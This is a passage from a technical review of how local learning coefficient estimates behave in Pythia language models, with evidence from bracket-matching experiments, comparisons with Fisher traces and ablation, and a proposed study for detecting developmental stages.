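A component that contributes more to the model's predictions should have more tightly constrained weights. To test this, Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between this ablation effect and the local LLC estimate was 0.64 over all 144 components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the feed-forward layers.

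The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and was slightly negative among the heads alone. The natural sample contained only 177 closing brackets, against 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the circuit had been identified only on the artificial strings. When the draws moved every weight by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the size of its matrix, the correlations were 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The "geometry of a component" therefore depends on a choice of scale that would not affect the true LLC.

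Changes during training matter more for detecting stages. With the Fisher trace as the measure of sensitivity, the adjusted correlation between changes in a component's sensitivity and changes in its ablation effect was 0.51. Most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A second set of strings gave a similar result. Pairing each component's trace with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random lowered the correlation to 0.26.

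One reason for the shared trend is that a component's Fisher trace depends heavily on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues traced the sources of each change in the trace by building hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change. Later layers, which determine how strongly the component's output affects the predictions, accounted for 44%, and the earlier layers that supply its input accounted for 35%. A jump in one head's trace can therefore come from learning in other parts of the network.

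The estimate at large τr² was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at only 0.13 with the model-wide median. However, the correlation with the ablation effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the bracket circuit, which are of most interest, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it.

A one-weight example suggests why. Let a component's output be cθ, where θ is its weight, currently 1, and c is how strongly the rest of the network amplifies it. The data determine θ, so the LLC is 1/2 for any value of c. The effect of removing the output is proportional to c², which can grow without limit. Ji and colleagues conclude that once a component has joined the circuit, its importance grows mostly in directions that are already constrained. A count of constrained directions can therefore increase when a component forms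 but reflect little of its later growth.

A much simpler measurement, which scales a component's output slightly up and down and records how fast the predictions change, did better. Changes in this measurement correlated at 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. When the adjustment included it, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation. The high correlation is not surprising, because scaling and ablation both change the size of the same output. But the scaling measurement takes only a few runs of the model and no sampling of weights, so LLC estimates are hard to justify if the only goal is to rank components by importance.

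Measuring components one at a time can also miss the importance of redundant ones. The eight first-layer heads are largely redundant for much of training. At step 32,000, removing them one at a time barely affected the model's preference for the right bracket, but removing all eight greatly reduced it. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their individual ablation effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing them together (0.03).

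### What the distant draws still contain

The chains that left the region still produced some signal. In the sweep, the SGLD estimates ranked components similarly on artificial strings and natural text, with a median correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.35 for ablation effects. At the final checkpoint, the estimates placed all eight first-layer heads among the top 23 components, and joint ablation confirmed that these heads were important as a group.

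The estimates also rose as the model learned to represent the distance back to the latest unmatched bracket. Ji and colleagues measured this learning with a linear probe, a simple readout fitted to the model's internal vectors. After the usual adjustments, the median correlation between a component's SGLD estimate and the probe's accuracy was 0.46 across checkpoints. None of their local measurements tracked the probe's accuracy this well. But the correlation was only 0.02 for changes between adjacent checkpoints, so the estimates followed the broad course of learning without identifying when the feature was forming.

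Weight size is part of the explanation. The noise has the same absolute size for every weight, so it disrupts components with small weights more. In a separate comparison that adjusted for training time, the inverse of the weight size alone had a correlation of 0.51 with the probe. Adding weight size to the adjustment lowered the SGLD estimate's correlation from 0.61 to 0.46 on strings with four bracket types, and left a correlation of 0.24 on strings with two. Some correlation remained, but when the sampler moves every weight by several times its size, the estimate partly reflects how large the weights were before sampling.

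### What this means for the compressibility study

Ji and colleagues did not rerun the estimates of Urdshals and colleagues, and several differences favour the earlier study. Urdshals and colleagues used preconditioned SGLD with γ = 300 and nβ = 30, and measured the loss on ordinary text from the Pile. That loss is much closer to what Pythia was trained to minimise, so a chain has less room to improve on the checkpoint. The negative estimates on brackets therefore don't carry over to this setup, and the published Pythia curves are positive. Preconditioning also makes steps smaller for weights with large gradients, which may protect the most sensitive parts of the model.

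γ = 300 is still not a tight restriction. It allows an otherwise unconstrained weight a standard deviation of 0.058, about 2.4 times the typical weight size of 0.024 in the bracket study. Even plain SGLD, at the nominal step size for Pythia-1B, would reach about 1.8 times the typical weight size in 100 steps.

The size of the estimates supports the same conclusion. The region allows the loss to change by up to 0.1, so at nβ = 30, draws inside a comparable region for ordinary text could not give an estimate above 3. The published values are in the hundreds, which is enough to show that the sampled models were well outside any region where the predictions are preserved.

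The bracket measurements also indicate roughly how inaccurate the quadratic formula is at this distance. With γ = 10⁶, random displacements raised the full model's loss on brackets by about 0.03. At γ = 300, the variance of each unconstrained weight is about 3,300 times larger, so a quadratic loss would rise by nearly 100 nats if the gradient did not limit the displacements. Uniform guessing gives a loss of only 10.8, so the real loss must level off well before that.

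The Pythia estimates are therefore better understood as measuring how much a large random disturbance raises the model's loss while the gradient partly counteracts it. This makes the close fit with quantization less surprising, because rounding the weights until the loss rises by 0.5 is also a large disturbance. But the chains probably do more than add noise. If they only added noise, the estimates should have tracked the models' tolerance to absolute Gaussian noise, and Urdshals and colleagues found no simple relationship between the two. That comparison isn't decisive, because their noise test stopped at a loss increase of 0.5 and the chains reached much larger increases.

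The bracket study leaves open whether such a measure can be useful. A response to large disturbances could still change when a model reorganises, and at the same training steps as the true LLC. Testing the sampler itself would take little compute, since one estimate for Pythia-1B should take about half an hour on one GPU at the speed reported for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The test could run the preconditioned sampler at γ = 300 and nβ = 30 on Pile text, record the displacement and the divergence from the checkpoint's predictions, and repeat the run with the gradient switched off. If the two runs gave curves of the same shape across checkpoints, that shape would reflect sensitivity to noise, and the sampler's use of the loss would add nothing to it.

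## Do estimates at scale show plateaus and transitions, or smooth drift?

The published LLC curves for large Pythia models drift smoothly upwards. Urdshals and colleagues describe a smooth rise in every model they studied with 160 million parameters or more. This is only weak evidence that large models learn without stages, because the curves start at step 2,000, after several other measurements have already changed the most, and the sampler may be too coarse to detect a stage.

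### Nine curves from step 2,000 to step 90,000

Urdshals and colleagues plotted the estimate against the training step for nine sizes of Pythia. It rises smoothly for the six largest (160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). The curves for the three smallest (14 million, 31 million and 70 million) are less regular. The clearest irregularity is a very large estimate for the 14-million-parameter model at step 90,000, probably caused by unstable training.

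"Smooth" describes how the plots look, not the result of a test. Urdshals and colleagues made these estimates to compare them with compressibility, so they did not look for points where the slope is close to zero the way Hoogland and colleagues did for their 3-million-parameter model. Someone reading such a plot would readily see a large fall in the estimate but could easily miss a short pause in a long rise.

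Steps 2,000 to 90,000 make up 62% of the training run but only 5.5 of the 17 doublings in step count between step 1 and the end. By step 2,000, each model had trained on 4.2 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the 3-million-parameter model needed to go through all four of its early stages. The missing checkpoints after step 90,000 matter less, since they cover only two thirds of a doubling.

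Model size may not explain why the estimates show stages in small models but not in large ones, because the sampler's step size also changes between the two groups, from 0.0003 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.0001 for the 160-million-parameter one. Running each of these models with the other's step size would separate the effect of model size from that of step size. Scaling down from the time needed for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, each estimate should take about ten minutes or less.

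All nine models share one data order, so curves from other model families would be a useful check. Among the earlier applications that Ji and colleagues list, the only other large model is a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Wang and colleagues sampled it to reweight training data, not to follow the coefficient through training.

### All 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues' sweep of Pythia-1B includes a full-model SGLD estimate at all 154 public checkpoints, including those from early in training. The curve looks almost exactly like the loss curve turned upside down. Across these checkpoints, the estimate's correlation with the negative of the loss on closing brackets was 0.989 for strings with two bracket types and 0.991 for strings with four.

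Part of this correlation comes from the formula, which subtracts the checkpoint's loss. If the sampled models had the same loss at every checkpoint, the correlation would be exactly 1, and the chains moved the weights so far that this nearly happened. When Ji and colleagues assumed a constant loss for the sampled models, the best-fitting constants, 9.04 and 9.81 nats per closing bracket, accounted for 86% and 92% of the variation in the estimates. Assuming the loss from uniform guessing, 10.8, gave a much worse fit, with an R² of 0.60 for four bracket types and −0.11 for two. A negative R² means that a flat line at the average estimate would fit better.

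From step 2,000 onwards, the constant-loss assumption accounts for only 18% and 49% of the variation. This is mildly encouraging for the period that Urdshals and colleagues studied, because it suggests that the later part of an LLC curve can reflect something besides the loss. But that need not be what the model has learned. The remaining variation could also come from sampling noise, or from changes in the size of the weights, which alter how much a fixed amount of noise added to them raises the loss.

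The estimates in this sweep are also very small. The full-model estimate is about 5.5 at the final checkpoint. If the model learned something that lowered its loss on closing brackets by 0.1 nats, and the sampled models lost that improvement, the estimate would rise by only 0.06.

The local measurements avoid this problem because their displacements stay close to the checkpoint. They show larger changes, including a turning point. In all 144 components, the Fisher trace falls during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and then partly recovers towards the end. For the eight first-layer heads combined, the trace is lowest at step 6,000, which is in the range where the LLC estimate for the whole model rises smoothly on ordinary text.

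This trough depends on how Ji and colleagues scaled the displacements, so it is weaker evidence of a boundary than a trough would normally be. In their main measurements, they scaled each displacement to the typical size of the weights at the end of training. For seven components, they also scaled it to the size of the weights at the current checkpoint. The table gives half the Fisher trace for two of these components.

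| Component | Scaled to | Step 0 | 512 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feed-forward layer | Final weights | 5.894 | 5.088 | 0.465 | 0.114 | 0.064 | 0.191 |
| First feed-forward layer | Current weights | 0.357 | 0.359 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.191 |
| A head in the 15th layer | Final weights | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| A head in the 15th layer | Current weights | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.050 |

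The attention head's trace falls and then recovers with the first scaling, but rises about fiftyfold without falling with the second. The weights are much smaller early in training, so a displacement based on their final size disturbs them far more. The true LLC would be the same under either scaling. The standard sampler has a similar weakness, because its pull towards the checkpoint depends on absolute distance. A turning point in an LLC curve could therefore come from growth in the weights.

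Ji and colleagues also tracked the ratio of the quartic part of the divergence to the quadratic part, which measures how strongly the geometry departs from a parabola. The ratio peaks between steps 128 and 512 and then decays. In the first feed-forward layer, it rises from about −17 at step 0 to 19 at step 512, then falls to 0.8 at step 2,000. A negative ratio means that the divergence initially levels off as the displacement grows, and a positive ratio means that it grows faster than a parabola.

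This early change is pronounced, but it does not look like individual components learning their own functions. The median rank correlation between two components' quartic curves is 0.93, and Ji and colleagues note that the quartic term also changes as the model's predictions become sharper, which affects all components together. The timing of the peak also depends on how the ratio is scaled. When scaled to current weights, the ratio for the first feed-forward layer is higher at step 2,000 than at step 512.

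The late rise in curvature is also larger than the increase in the number of constrained directions. Among 33 closely studied components, the median Fisher trace grew about 2.6-fold between steps 8,000 and 143,000. The corresponding LLC estimate at a high temperature setting (τr² = 10⁶), which behaves more like a count of constrained directions, grew only about 1.5-fold, a rough figure calculated from published medians. Most of the late rise in curvature therefore seems to come from directions that were already steep.

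### What else changes before step 2,000?

Other measurements on Pythia change sharply early in training. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's internal vectors change from layer to layer as it reads a document. They summarised the vectors at each layer with two numbers: how distinguishable the document is from others, and how many directions its tokens vary in. In trained models, both numbers settle in a small central region in the deeper layers, whereas in most untrained networks they drift away from that region.

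Song and colleagues measured the fraction of deep-layer states inside the central region at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Between steps 256 and 512, it jumped from almost zero to the vast majority of states. In the same interval, the inertia coefficient, which describes how much the change at one layer carries over to the next, dropped to about zero. They interpret the change as a phase transition.

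The spacing of the checkpoints limits the evidence for an abrupt change. The public release has none between steps 256 and 512, so a change spread evenly over that interval would look the same as a sudden one. The fraction can also exaggerate a change, because a tight cluster of states that moves gradually across a boundary produces a sudden jump in the count. The inertia coefficient does not have this second problem, so it is better evidence. A third measure, the rate at which nearby trajectories converge, became positive without a jump, but Song and colleagues grouped checkpoints to estimate it, which would blur any jump.

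Models' predictions also change in a regular order during training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to about 78,000 words with n-gram probabilities. An n-gram probability is the chance of a word given the n − 1 words before it, estimated only from counts in the training text. The models' correlation with single-word frequencies peaked first, then the correlation with two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. The order was the same in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and changing the random seed made very little difference.

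This resembles the first boundary in the 3-million-parameter model, which came when the model's predictions were closest to the frequencies of adjacent token pairs. But Michaelov and colleagues' phases overlap, because the correlation with longer sequences rises while that with shorter ones falls. The phases are useful for identifying when a model learns something, but they don't imply that its LLC has plateaus.

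Pythia-1B also learns much of its bracket matching early. Ji and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the distance back to the latest unmatched bracket. On strings with two bracket types, the probe's R² rose from 0.034 at step 0 to 0.558 at step 2,000 and 0.684 at the end of training. About four fifths of the gain came before Urdshals and colleagues' curves start.

Some reorganisations happen later in training. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads lowered Pythia-1B's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. The two figures were 2.79 and 0.70 at step 64,000, and 1.56 and 1.33 at the final checkpoint. The heads had gone from compensating for one another's removal to being needed individually, although the intact model's preference for the correct bracket was almost the same at the final checkpoint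 as at step 32,000. Because the change was spread over a long period, a curve that rises smoothly during this time could be accurate.

### Why the curves might be smooth

The simplest explanation is that large models have no distinct stages after step 2,000. They learn many things at once, and each may develop gradually. The published LLC curves are consistent with this explanation, but also with at least four others.

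**Many small transitions.** Suppose an estimate rises by 100 over 100 intervals between checkpoints, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The difference between two neighbouring estimates then has an error with a standard deviation of about 7. If the whole rise happens in one interval, the difference across that interval is about 100, which is easy to detect.

Now suppose the rise consists of 100 abrupt transitions of height 1, scattered at random. Each interval contains one on average, but some contain none and a few contain three or more. The differences between neighbouring estimates have a standard deviation of 7.14, compared with 7.07 for a steady rise, and 100 intervals are too few to distinguish the two. Detecting a single step of height 1 at three standard deviations would take about 450 estimates at each of the two checkpoints around it, or some 3,150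 GPU-hours in total for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Even perfect estimates would give only the number of transitions in each interval, not whether each one was abrupt.

Measuring components separately would mean fewer transitions are added together in each curve. In the 3-million-parameter model, the two induction heads developed thousands of steps apart, within a single stage of the full curve. The roles of components in Pythia-1B may well develop at different times too, since the effects of removing them have a median pairwise correlation of only 0.47. Their Fisher traces have a median pairwise rank correlation of 0.91, but this is weak evidence against separate transitions because a component's trace depends mostly on the rest of the network.

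Missing early checkpoints are the explanation with the most direct support, because so many other measurements change before step 2,000. However, they cannot explain why the estimates change smoothly after that step. The estimates could also rise smoothly through all of the early changes, so an LLC curve that covered this period might not show boundaries either.

At Urdshals and colleagues' setting of nβ = 30, a change has to affect the average loss considerably before it is visible in the estimate. Suppose the model learns something that lowers the loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens, or by 0.01 on average. If the sampled models lose this ability completely, their loss is the same as before the model learned it, and the estimate rises by 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. A step of height 5 would require the average loss to fall by about 0.17, which would probably be visible in the loss curve as well.

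A higher nβ should make smaller changes visible, as Chen and Murfet's account of temperature as a resolution setting implies. The gain would be less than proportional to the increase in nβ if the sampled models also stayed closer to the checkpoint and kept part of the new ability.

Loss curves are smooth, so an estimate dominated by the checkpoint's loss will be smooth too. The correlations of 0.99 in Pythia-1B show that this can happen, but Ji and colleagues used an nβ of 1.77, plain SGLD and a loss restricted to brackets. Readers can check Urdshals and colleagues' curves for this effect by multiplying the fall in loss between steps 2,000 and 90,000 by 30 and comparing the result with the rise in the estimate. A fall of 0.5, for example, would account for a rise of 15. Any further rise would have to come from an increase in the sampled models' loss, and that is the part of the curve to search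 for stages.

### A study that could decide between them

Much of the material for a first test already exists. Michaelov and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter transformer with Pythia's architecture, a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and a 169-million-parameter RWKV model on the same sequences of text. Mamba and RWKV carry information along the text without a transformer's attention mechanism. They trained each model with six seeds and saved 73 checkpoints per run over 4,000 steps. Each run covers about 2.1 billion tokens, as many as the original Pythia models were trained on in their first 1,000 steps, for which only 12 checkpoints are public. That is also enough tokens to cover all four early stages of the 3-million-parameter model. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the six transformer runs should take roughly 70 GPU-hours.

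For a billion-parameter model, someone would have to repeat the beginning of training and save more checkpoints. Saving 32 checkpoints per doubling of the step count, from step 64 to step 4,096, would produce about 200. Training a 1-billion-parameter model for that long takes about 36 hours on one H200, at a plausible 400 trillion operations per second. Three seeds and three combinations of sampler settings would require 1,800 LLC estimates, or about 900 GPU-hours. Including training, the total would be about 1,000 GPU-hours, less than twice the GPU time needed for one full curve for Pythia-6.9B.

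The three combinations could be Urdshals and colleagues' settings, those settings with nβ ten times higher, and those settings with γ ten times higher, with the step size and chain length adjusted to keep the sampler stable. Each checkpoint should use different noise, because reusing it, as Hoogland and colleagues did, makes a curve look smoother than its accuracy justifies. Repeating the estimate at some checkpoints would measure the remaining error. The researchers should also report the sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss separately, and run some chains without the gradient to measure how much of the curve comes from noise alone.

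Researchers could then compare a smooth description of each curve, in which the slope changes only slowly with the logarithm of the training step, with a piecewise one, in which nearly level stretches alternate with short transitions. A broad transition is no different from a smooth bend, so they need to set a maximum transition width in advance. A quarter of a doubling in the training step would be reasonable and would contain about eight checkpoints.

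The piecewise description has more parameters, so it can fit noise more closely. To allow for this, the researchers could fit both descriptions to every other checkpoint and compare their errors on the rest. They could also simulate 1,000 curves from the smooth description, add realistic noise, and count how often the piecewise description fits better by at least as much as it did on the real data. If that happens in 300 of the simulated curves, the better fit on the real data is little evidence of stages.

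Any boundaries should then match changes that the researchers have dated without using the LLC. Good candidates are the peaks in correlation with n-grams, the drop in Song and colleagues' inertia coefficient, and the formation of induction heads. The list has to be short and fixed beforehand. Suppose it contains four dates, and a boundary counts as a match if it falls within a tenth of a doubling of one of them. The matching windows cover 0.8 of the six doublings, or 13%, so three boundaries placed at random would all match about once in 420 tries. With 12 dates, the windows could cover 40% of the range, and three random boundaries would all match about once in 16 tries.

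Comparing seeds alone won't show whether a boundary follows a particular change, because the n-gram peaks come at nearly the same step in every seed. Comparing architectures can help. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order of n-gram peaks in transformers, Mamba and RWKV, so a boundary that comes from learning n-grams should appear in all three. A boundary that appears only in the transformers would more likely come from their attention heads.

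The results would also distinguish between the explanations for smoothness. If single heads showed clear transitions but the full model did not, small transitions would be adding up to a smooth curve. If boundaries appeared only at the higher nβ, the existing estimates would be too coarse to show them. If the smooth description fit better at every setting, for both the full model and its components, while the n-gram peaks and induction heads appeared when expected, the LLC estimate would not be useful for detecting stages in models of this size.
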